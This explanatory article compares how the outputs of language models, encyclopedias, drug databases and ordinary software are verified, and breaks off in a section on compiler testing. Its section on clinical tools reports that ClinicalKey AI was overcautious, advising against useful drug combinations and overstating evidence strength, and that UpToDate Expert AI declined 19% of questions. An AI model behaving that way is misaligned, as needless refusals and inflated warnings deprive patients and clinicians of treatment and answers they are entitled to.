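# Verifying the outputs of large language models, compared with reference works and deterministic software

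## What it means to verify an answer

Verifying an answer means checking it against something independent of the system that produced it, such as a document, a calculation or an expert's knowledge. A large language model generates text one small piece at a time by computing how the text so far is likely to continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them questions they could also answer with an encyclopedia, a medical handbook, a database or a spreadsheet. Reference works and ordinary programs contain errors too, but their makers and users can work from a text that stays the same between readings or from a precise statement of what the program should do. A language model generates a new answer for each request, and for most questions nobody has written down beforehand what a right answer would contain.

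### One question asked in three places

Take a small factual question: what is the birthplace of the American physicist Richard Feynman?

A web archive holds Wikipedia's article *Richard Feynman* as it stood on 1 January 2017. The article gives Queens, New York City, as Feynman's birthplace, with a numbered footnote citing a source. A reader who doubts the claim can look up the source, compare the archived text with today's, and raise an objection with the article's editors.

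A database query returns a field instead of a sentence. In OpenSanctions, a database for screening people and companies, Feynman's place of birth is "Far Rockaway · Queens", a neighbourhood and its borough. Each field links to its sources, and a notice identifies Wikidata, the Wikipedia community's structured database, as the record's source. A sceptic can repeat the query, get the same field, and concentrate on whether the entry is right. Another database, from the American Institute of Physics, lists only "New York (N.Y.)" in its record *Richard P. Feynman*.

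Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to one language model, a version of Qwen3, and published the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and as "New York City" in the other 8. A reader who receives one of these answers has no footnote, editor or earlier version to consult. Asking again is not an independent check, because the new answer comes from the same system, so the reader has to check the claim against another source.

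Other sources disagree about where Feynman was born. Caltech Archives' *Guide to the Papers of Richard Phillips Feynman, 1933-1988* lists Queens. The facts page on the Nobel Prize site, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Richard P. Feynman* (2025), lists New York without a borough. The Jewish Journal places his birth in Manhattan and his childhood in Far Rockaway. The fact box in MacTutor's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, an entry in an online history of mathematics, lists Far Rockaway, but according to the biography below it, his parents moved into a Manhattan apartment the year before he was born and settled in Far Rockaway when he was ten. In an interview recorded by Weiner (1966), *Richard Feynman*, Feynman could not place his birth more precisely than New York and remembered no home before Far Rockaway.

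The more detailed accounts tend to give Manhattan as the birthplace, and some writers may have confused it with the childhood home. A birth certificate would settle the question, but counting sources would not, because they are not all independent. OpenSanctions took its entry from Wikidata, so its agreement with Wikipedia adds little evidence. Developers train language models on large collections of web text, which commonly include Wikipedia, so a model's answer of "Queens" may add no evidence either.

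### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes in all the tokens so far, including the user's question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, a step called sampling. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Recent models often use the same loop to generate working text before the answer.

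The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities is

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

where s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose that after the words "Feynman was born in" only two tokens are in play, "Queens" with a score of 12 and "New" with a score of 10. At a temperature of 1 "Queens" has a probability of about 88%. At 0.5 that rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 73%. The formula breaks down at 0, where by convention the software always takes the token with the highest score.

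A teaching page in the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* shows how temperature affects the answers to a request for one unconventional cat name, run three times at each setting. At a temperature of 0.2, all three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame". At 1.4, they were "SpaghettiOs", "Zorblax" and "Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews".

Computers make such random choices with a pseudo-random generator, which computes a long, random-looking series of numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, scores and settings, the software picks the same tokens. On a commercial service, however, the scores can shift slightly between requests, so Google Cloud offers only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the user fixes the seed. Users cannot always control the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request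 that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026.

He ran all of his thousand Feynman requests at temperature 0. The answers still differed, because small numerical differences on the server can change which token the model picks when the top scores are close. The answers matched for 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", and first differed at the 103rd, where the two leading candidates must have had nearly equal scores. The split of 992 to 8 therefore mostly reflects how often the numerical noise led to each candidate, not the model's confidence in Queens.

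The scores in this loop come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has adjusted so that the model predicts its training text well. The software never looks up a record of Feynman's birth. The same calculation produces true and false continuations, and both can read equally well. Hallucination is the usual word for a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources.

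### Answering from training and answering from documents

When a model answers from training alone, it relies on parameters shaped by a great many texts rather than on a particular document. A user cannot trace a sentence back to the texts that shaped it. If the user asks for a source, the model generates a reference the same way it generated the claim, so the reference may be real and relevant, or it may be made up.

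In retrieval, software searches web pages or a private collection before or during the answer, and adds the passages it finds to the text that the model is continuing. If that text includes the Caltech guide, the model will probably write "Queens", since the passage makes that continuation very likely. If it includes the Jewish Journal's article instead, the model will probably write "Manhattan". Retrieval also gives a sceptical reader a list of documents to open.

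Anthropic's platform lets customers switch its web search and web fetching tools on or off and restrict them to chosen domains. A hospital could confine these tools to its own guidelines and two or three journals, and a reviewer would then know that any retrieved passage came from one of those sources. But the model still composes its answer token by token, so it can misreport a passage, combine two passages into a claim that neither contains, or add something from training and put it next to a citation.

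### Five questions in one

"Can this answer be verified?" runs together five questions, and different evidence settles each of them.

- *Correctness: is the answer true, or does it do what the user asked?* "Queens" is correct if Feynman's mother gave birth there. If she gave birth in Manhattan it is wrong, however many reference works repeat it.
- *Support: does the cited source contain what the answer attributes to it?* "Queens" with a citation to the Nobel facts page lacks support, because the page names no borough. The same word with a citation to the Caltech guide has it.
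- *Reproducibility: does the same input yield the same output again?* He's thousand requests yielded two versions of the birthplace. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own service on 30 November 2026, and after a retirement nobody can rerun a request there at all.
- *Provenance: which model, settings, sources and time did the output come from?* A sentence about Feynman in a student's essay shows none of this by itself. A saved record with the model's name, the date, the settings and the retrieved pages does.
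- *Reliability: how often is the system right over a stated range of questions?* One correct birthplace says very little about the next. A tester could ask for the birthplaces of 200 physicists, compare the answers with birth records and count.

Verification is often partial. For example, some providers now put a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, in generated text. In November 2026, Anthropic listed three Claude models whose text carries one. Detecting this watermark is evidence that a Claude model wrote the text, but not evidence of whether the text is true.

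### Repeatable errors and variable truths

A system is deterministic if its input and internal state fix its output, whether or not that output is correct. People who worry that a chatbot gives a different answer every time often have in mind a calculator, which is both deterministic and nearly always right.

Microsoft Excel has wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year since its first release. Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year* states that, in the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 had no 29 February. Because Excel counts that day, its day-of-the-week function is wrong for every date before 1 March 1900, in every copy of the program and on every run. For example, it returns Sunday for 1 January 1900, which was a Monday.

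Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* acknowledges the error and traces it to Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet whose date numbering Excel adopted so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Fixing the error would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, which Microsoft judges worse than showing the wrong weekday for dates that few people use. PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly assumes 1900 was a leap year* found the error still in place in 2026.

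He's Feynman runs show the reverse. If the question is only which city Feynman came from, all 1,000 answers were correct despite their different wording, because Queens is part of New York City. But if the question is which borough he came from, and the Manhattan account is true, then the 992 answers that agreed on Queens were wrong, while the other 8 were correct but didn't name the borough.

Thinking Machines then replaced the parts of the software that let the scores drift, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This helps anyone who needs to repeat a run, but it doesn't verify the birthplace, because the repaired system will produce the same phrase every time whether or not it is correct.

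Human publishers' answers vary too. For Feynman's birthday, the magazine Physics Today published *Richard Feynman* (2015), which gives his birthplace as Queens, and *Richard Feynman (1918–88)* (2017), which gives it as New York City. Readers rarely mind, because each article stays as printed and they can cite either one.

A cited source can also support a false answer or fail to support a true one. The Caltech guide, cited for "Queens", fully supports that answer, which may still be false. "Manhattan" may well be true, even though the Nobel page cited for it doesn't support the borough. A reader who checks only whether the source supports the answer would accept "Queens" and reject "Manhattan".

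### What programs and reference works offer a checker

An ordinary program's runs are repeatable, so a tester who finds a wrong result can reproduce it, change one thing and see whether the error goes away. A programmer with access to the code can also read it line by line. In the best case, there is also a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. The leap-year rule, for example, fits in a sentence and covers every year. Under that rule 1900 was not a leap year, so Excel is wrong to treat it as one, even though Excel does exactly what its programmers intended.

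A language model's parameters are also fixed numbers, and for some models anybody can download them, but a programmer can't learn from reading them why the model scored "Queens" above "New". A request such as "Tell me about Richard Feynman" has no specification, and two good answers to it could have hardly a sentence in common. Answers to narrower requests are easier to verify. If the user asks for a function that tests for leap years, the model's code can be checked against the calendar rule, as Excel can.

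A reference work has a fixed text, so two readers who disagree about an entry can look at the same words and check the edition or date to see whether they have the same version. Someone is also responsible for the content. The Caltech guide names the three people who processed the papers, Charlotte Erwin, Carol Finerman and David Valone. It gives 1 July 1993 as the date they finished and September 2002 as the date of an update. MacTutor names its authors, J J O'Connor and E F Robertson, and lists the books and articles they used. A reader who finds a mistake can write to them, and a correction then reaches everyone who opens the page afterwards, whereas correcting a chatbot in conversation usually affects only that conversation.

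These arrangements make errors easier to find and fix, but how often errors remain has to be measured. For example, MacTutor's entry on Feynman is signed, dated and well referenced, but its fact box and biography are still inconsistent, and it was last updated in August 2002.

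## How reference works are checked, and how models compare with them

Most of the checking of a reference work happens before readers see it. At a traditional encyclopedia, an expert writes the entry and editors check its facts and wording. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), a reply to critics, Encyclopædia Britannica says its editors revise the text continuously, consult thousands of outside contributors and advisers, and investigate any claim of error they learn of. It says they also confirm what experts tell them, because everyone makes mistakes. After publication, print publishers correct mistakes in new editions and lists of errata, and online publishers can change the entry itself.

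Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief and lets almost anyone write, so its rules rely on citations. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes the main ones. Under the *Verifiability* policy, readers must be able to trace information to a reliable published source. *No original research* bars editors from adding their own analysis, and the *Reliable sources* guideline explains how to judge which publications qualify. Every article also has a public revision history showing who changed what.

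These rules check whether a published source supports a claim, not whether the claim is correct. An editor who had seen an unpublished birth certificate for Feynman could not use it, even if it proved where he was born.

### Nature's test of two encyclopedias

In 2005 the journal Nature compared the accuracy of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its news staff chose 50 scientific subjects, took the entry on each from both encyclopedias' websites, and sent each pair to an expert on the subject without saying which entry came from which encyclopedia. The staff then counted the factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements that the experts noted in the 42 usable reviews.

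Nature published the results that December as *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*. The reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. Each encyclopedia had only four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about him, counted 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry and 8 in Britannica's.

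Britannica called for a retraction. It pointed out that a third more errors is a large difference, although Nature's summary had Wikipedia coming "close". It also objected to how Nature had prepared and scored the entries:

- Some texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or its student encyclopedia, not from the main work.
- One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and then listed omissions that the rest of the article covered.
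- For the aldol reaction in chemistry, Nature had joined passages from two articles with linking text of its own.
- Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims. One reviewer had marked the spelling of the Italian town of Crotone as an error, though the US Board on Geographic Names prefers that spelling.
- Some "errors" were differences of opinion, such as whether an article for general readers on the Haber-Bosch process needs the chemical equation.

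Nature (2006) refused to retract, explaining that it had set out to compare the two websites and that searches of Britannica's site returned yearbook and student articles. It had shortened some entries from both encyclopedias to make their lengths comparable. It admitted that it had not verified the reviewers' criticisms, but argued that any mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally because the reviewers did not know which one they were reading. In a longer, point-by-point reply, Nature conceded that the joined text on the aldol reaction may have confused the reviewer, and noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the 123 points.

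Some of the disputed points were errors even if Britannica's objections were correct. For example, its entry listed Mendeleev as the 17th child in his family, while the reviewer put him 13th. Britannica objected that he may have been the 13th or the 14th.

Nature's argument from blind review supports its ranking of the two encyclopedias but not the size of the gap between them, because unfounded criticisms that fall evenly on both make them look more alike than they are. Suppose that 60 of Britannica's 123 points were unfounded, about the most it can have disputed, and that the reviewers made 60 equally unfounded criticisms of Wikipedia. That would leave 63 real errors in Britannica and 102 in Wikipedia, or about 60% more, instead of the third more that Nature's counts give.

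The counts also don't show what share of statements were correct, since nobody counted the correct ones. They describe 42 science entries as they stood in 2005, when Wikipedia was four years old.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Even in peer-reviewed medical papers, many cited sources don't support the statements attributed to them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared medical papers with the sources they cited. The studies examined about 32,000 "quotations", which here means any statements attributed to a source, whether verbatim or paraphrased.

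The pooled estimate was that 16.9% of quotations were inaccurate (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all, occurred in 8.0% of quotations. One of the early studies found papers that made firm statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error it found was a reference to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

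The quotations dated from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas found no sign of improvement over that time. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, had somewhat fewer errors, but the relationship was weak.

Error rates vary widely between studies, and according to the same paper, a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some of the variation comes from definitions. Many researchers also count a secondary quotation as an error, meaning a citation to a review article that merely repeats somebody else's finding, even though the claim itself may be accurate. Most of the studies looked at research articles and few at reviews or other summaries, so the rate for clinical handbooks may be different. Still, anyone who measures how often a chatbot's citations fail should compare the result with the rate in peer-reviewed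 medicine rather than with zero.

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Readers can also check a fixed text without an outside source by looking for statements that cannot both be true, like those in MacTutor's entry on Feynman. Doing this across all of Wikipedia is too much for unaided readers, because the conflicting statement may be in any of its millions of articles.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used a language model to find possible contradictions in Wikipedia and had people check them. Their program, CLAIRE, takes atomic claims, which each state a single fact. For each claim, it searches Wikipedia for related passages and distinguishes between people or things with similar names. It then scores how likely it is that some passage contradicts the claim. The team ran it on 700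 claims drawn at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and the researchers confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, were contradicted by other text in Wikipedia. The margin of error is plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, and the true rate may be higher because the program can miss contradictions.

In one case, an article correctly dated the creation of the duchy of Châtellerault to 1515, when François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title, but a table in another article dated it to 1492, the year he was born. In a larger set of 331 contradictory claims that the team collected from prominent articles, more than half involved a numerical discrepancy, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by one.

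The 3.3% figure measures how often Wikipedia's statements contradict each other, not how often they are wrong. A statement that conflicts with another may still be right, and CLAIRE will miss an error that every article repeats. If Feynman was born in Manhattan but every article that gives his birthplace says Queens, CLAIRE will find no contradiction.

Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools of their choice, including search engines and chatbots. Each editor spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another without it. But nearly half of what CLAIRE flagged in the random sample was not a contradiction, so it is useful mainly for finding claims that people should check.

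### Drug databases that disagree

Doctors and pharmacists use interaction databases to check whether two drugs are safe to take together. Specialists compile and regularly revise these databases, but different databases often give conflicting answers about the same two drugs.

Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, used the databases Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com to check 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. All the patients were taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with certain other drugs. The databases flagged 1,143 different pairs of drugs in total. Only 107 of these pairs appeared in all three databases, and 799 appeared in just one. Of the 107, only 39 had the same severity rating in all three. For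 example, the interaction between the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac is rated major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp.

Interaction checkers also give differing results for other drugs. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six common antidepressants. For each antidepressant, only 12% to 20% of the drugs that at least one checker listed as interacting were listed by all five. The overlap was even smaller for herbal medicines. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, only 2 of 120 herb-drug pairs were flagged by all four databases.

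Part of the disagreement arises because the databases rate risk on different scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland and had to reconcile scales of four, five and six risk levels. Editors also set different thresholds for how much evidence justifies a warning. A longer list includes more of the real dangers but also more warnings that make no difference to the patient. Xu and colleagues cite research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of interaction alerts.

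So two databases can disagree without either having made a factual mistake, and nobody has a master list to check them against. This makes it harder to use any one database to grade a language model.

### ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug

ClinicalKey AI, Elsevier's tool for clinicians, retrieves passages from the publisher's medical literature and uses a language model to write an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compares it with Lexidrug (formerly Lexicomp) on 280 pairs of drugs known to interact. The researchers gave ClinicalKey AI the same seven-part request for every pair and read Lexidrug's full entries for the same information.

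ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug agreed in over 99% of cases on the mechanism, meaning whether one drug changes the other's level in the body, adds to its effect or opposes it. Their recommendations to doctors differed. ClinicalKey AI advised against the combination for 174 pairs, compared with 110 for Lexidrug. Lexidrug recommended modifying the treatment, for instance by changing a dose, for 108 pairs, compared with 32 for ClinicalKey AI.

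The researchers describe ClinicalKey AI as overcautious, for example in cancer treatment. Some cancer drugs need stomach acid to be absorbed well, and common acid-reducing medicines can cut the amount that reaches the blood by 40% to 60%. The model tended to rule out the combination, which could leave a patient with untreated symptoms or a less effective cancer drug.

Shareef and colleagues found that Lexicomp (now Lexidrug) classed about 5% of the interactions it flagged as major, compared with about 45% in Micromedex. A model that rates interactions as more severe than Lexidrug does might therefore still be in line with Micromedex.

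The difference in evidence ratings is harder to explain as a matter of preference. ClinicalKey AI rated the evidence "high" for 85% of the pairs, while Lexidrug did so for 23.5%. Lexidrug's editors grade evidence by the kind of study behind a warning, so a few case reports get a low grade. The researchers suspect that the model instead rates evidence as strong when it comes from a detailed article in a reputable journal. A doctor who sees "high" could then decide against a useful drug because of a risk reported in only a handful of patients.

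ClinicalKey AI also gave more detail, naming alternative drugs for 278 pairs while Lexidrug named them for 150. But the researchers had asked it for alternatives, and a model nearly always produces something when asked, while an editor with nothing to report leaves the field blank. The researchers recorded whether each source offered alternatives but did not test whether the alternatives were suitable.

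### General models and clinical AI tools

The best-known comparison appeared in Nature Medicine in June 2026. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone tested three general models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two question-answering tools for clinicians. UpToDate is a clinical reference work that many doctors consult, but UpToDate Expert AI is a language model built on that work. The study therefore compared models with other models and did not test the UpToDate articles themselves.

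The study had three parts. The first used 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians. The third used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own GPT chatbot during their work. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Dennstädt gives the results in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise.

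| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Physicians' rating, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models did better in all three parts, though Claude led OpenEvidence by only three questions on MedQA. The journal also published the study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' criticisms and the authors' answers.

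One referee objected that OpenAI had made both HealthBench and one of the models being tested, and that an OpenAI model had done all the grading in the first draft. In the revision, a majority vote of three language models acting as judges replaced that model. But the three judges were general models that were also being tested, so the HealthBench column deserves the least weight. MedQA's weakness is that its questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

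The part of the study that used clinicians' questions, which had never been public, was added in response to the referees. It is the best evidence in the study, but the physicians' ratings are noisy. Their agreement on the exact score of a single answer was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But two physicians' scores were within one point of each other about nine times in ten, and each of the twelve physicians rated the general models higher on average than the clinical tools.

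The overall rating also mixes correctness with style. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the paper concludes that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The physicians flagged harmful content and hallucinations at rates that did not differ significantly between systems. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Declining doesn't help a doctor who needs an answer quickly, though it may be better than guessing.

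Both companies disputed the study. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for marking the answers. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. A later preprint found the reverse, that OpenEvidence did better than the general models. OpenEvidence had helped design and carry out the data collection for that study, and had paid the physicians who rated the answers.

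The finding that general models can match tools built for medicine is plausible, and several outside experts told Spichak they had expected it. But it doesn't settle which product a hospital should buy, because the physicians were rating texts and neither study measured what happened to patients.

### Chatbots and medical librarians

At some hospitals, a doctor with a difficult question can ask an information scientist, a librarian with medical training who searches the literature and writes a summary. These summaries are closer to what people want from a chatbot than answers to exam questions are. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*, compared such summaries with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok.

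The team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center worked through these steps:

1. Three of the chatbots wrote 45 clinical questions, and an information scientist with medical training removed any that made no medical sense.
2. For each question, an information scientist searched the PubMed database and wrote a summary, a job that has historically taken the team about eight hours.
3. All five chatbots answered the same questions, which gave 225 answers.
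4. The chatbots reduced every text to a list of key points, and information scientists checked that the lists were accurate.
5. Pairs of information scientists compared the lists.

Of the 225 answers, 47 (20.9%) fully matched the information scientist's summary, 177 matched in part, and one did not match at all. In 151 of the partial matches, the two texts agreed on every point they had in common and differed only because one or both contained extra points. Usually the information scientist's summary had more of these. The remaining 27 answers, or 12% of the total, disagreed with the summary.

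Blasingame and colleagues did not assume their own summaries were correct, because no clinical expert had reviewed them. Where a chatbot and a librarian disagreed, either could have been right. The reviewers also knew which text came from a chatbot, and one reviewer in each pair had written the summary being compared. The chatbots were free versions from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it separates disagreement from incompleteness, which a single accuracy score would combine.

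### When a model writes the encyclopedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. Musk presented it as a corrective to political bias in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles stay published, unlike a chatbot's answers, so researchers could compare them with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects.

At launch, much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) collected nearly all of its 885,279 articles within three days. Of these, 56% carried a notice acknowledging that their content came from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice were also copies. For example, the entry on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of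 articles and also found two groups, one close to Wikipedia and the other very different from it. Overall, Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and had fewer references per word.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia also differ in the sources they cite. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates frequently discussed websites from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis found at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for an arm of the foundation behind it, although he did this research independently. But ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Sites of very low quality made up three times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's, though still only 0.03%.

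The text has changed since then. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles averaged 21.8 citations per 1,000 words, and Wikipedia's averaged 34.0. Academic sources' share of citations was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia, while the share from user-generated content, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

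Triedman and Mantzarlis had seemed to find the opposite about academic sources, since 19 of the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most were academic, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's. The disagreement is probably due in large part to method, because they counted websites, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation by the work cited. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of websites misses the scholarly books among them.

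Grokipedia also adds citations at an unusually steady rate, about 21 for every additional 1,000 words, while Wikipedia's rate varies far more from article to article. Human editors tend to add references where a claim is contentious or someone has challenged it. Grokipedia's even rate may mean that its software adds citations whether or not a claim needs them, but this doesn't prove that the citations are bad. Whatever the type of source, a reader still has to open it to check that it supports the sentence.

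*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four models to rate articles about members of governments, and they rated more of Grokipedia's articles than Wikipedia's as biased. This result depends on the models' judgment, and they may have biases of their own.

xAI has not disclosed the process behind the articles, so nobody outside the company can check it, though *LLMpedia* (2026) identifies an article whose published text still contained traces of calls to retrieval tools. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit the articles themselves, and the AI system plays a central part in deciding what changes.

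### Correcting an error for every reader

After Nature's comparison, Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica both corrected entries that its reviewers had criticised. Each reviewer had examined one subject once, but everyone who later looked up a corrected entry benefited, whether or not they knew of the comparison. The corrections also began to make Nature's error counts, 162 for Wikipedia and 123 for Britannica, out of date.

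The twelve physicians in the NYU Langone study rated 600 answers, and some noted omissions that could affect a patient's safety. Their comments could help a hospital choose a product or a company improve its next version. But the company has no stored answer to correct, and the next doctor who asks a similar question may get an answer with the same omission.

A fixed text has this advantage whether a person or a model wrote it. If a reader persuades Grokipedia's system to correct a date in a model-written article, the next visitor sees the corrected date. A hospital could get the same benefit by having a pharmacist review a model's answers to the hospital's 200 most common drug questions and then publishing them as a handbook.

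Someone still has to find the error and report it, and correcting the original does not correct the copies. Any Wikipedia reader could have corrected the 23 contradictions that Semnani and colleagues confirmed, but nobody had. Even if an editor corrects the sentence about the Mejia power station in Wikipedia, the copy in Grokipedia does not change.

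## How deterministic software is checked, and where that fails

An editor who corrects an encyclopedia entry changes one statement. A programmer who corrects one line of code may change the program's output for thousands of inputs, including some that it handled correctly before. Testers therefore check a program by running it on many inputs, usually in these steps:

1. Write a specification.
2. Choose inputs, including unusual ones where the rules change.
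3. Run the program and compare each output with a test oracle, which is whatever tells the tester what the right output would have been.
4. If an output is wrong, find the fault in the code and fix it.
5. Rerun every test, including those that passed before, in case the fix has broken something. Programmers call this regression testing.

### Three versions of a leap-year function

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that returns whether a given year is a leap year. The specification is the Gregorian rule that Excel breaks for 1900. The first version checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and a tester tries it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. All three answers are right, but the function is wrong for 1900.

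| Year | Right answer | Version 1: divisible by 4 | Version 2: divisible by 4 but not by 100 | Version 3: as version 2, but also yes if divisible by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 1900 | no | **yes** | no | no |

More tests might not have helped. Version 1 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a tester could try all 199 of those years without finding the error. Once somebody reports that 1900 fails, the programmer writes version 2, which fixes 1900 but breaks 2000. The tester will miss the new error if they rerun only the failed test instead of all four.

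A tester could check this function for every year anyone is likely to need, but most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, a common size, has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. Passing tests show that a program is right for the inputs tested, and the tester has to assume that it is right for the rest.

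### When nobody knows the right output

The calendar rule is a perfect oracle for the leap-year function, but many programs have no comparable rule. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if people write them to find an answer they don't already have. A simulation of next month's weather is one example. Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones.

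*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys what testers use instead. They can compare the output with that of an earlier version or of a second program that another team wrote independently. They can also look for obvious faults, such as a crash. If none of this is enough, a person has to judge each output. Formal specifications are rare in practice and go out of date quickly.

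Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. Checking only for crashes is unsound, because a program can run without crashing and still print the wrong number. An oracle that accepts only one exact wording is incomplete, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

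Metamorphic testing is a partial answer to the oracle problem. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any single input, only how the outputs for different inputs should be related. Take a program that computes powers of e, the mathematical constant of about 2.718. For any number a,

e^a × e^(−a) = 1

If the program returns 1.34986 for a = 0.3 and 0.74082 for a = −0.3, the two results multiply to 1, apart from rounding. If it returned 0.75082 for −0.3, the product would be about 1.0135, and the tester would know that at least one of the results was wrong, but not which one. But a program that computed powers of 2 instead of powers of e would pass this test for every value of a, because 2^a × 2^(−a) is also 1.

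The relation can be an inequality rather than an equation. Zhou and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, tested search engines this way. For example, a search for pages that contain either of two terms should find at least as many pages as a search for one of them alone. For programs whose output varies from run to run, testers can run each input many times and check the relation statistically.

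### Testing compilers with random programs

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. If the compiler has a fault, a correct program can give wrong results, and the programmer may search the code for a mistake that isn't there. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers for the programming language C with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

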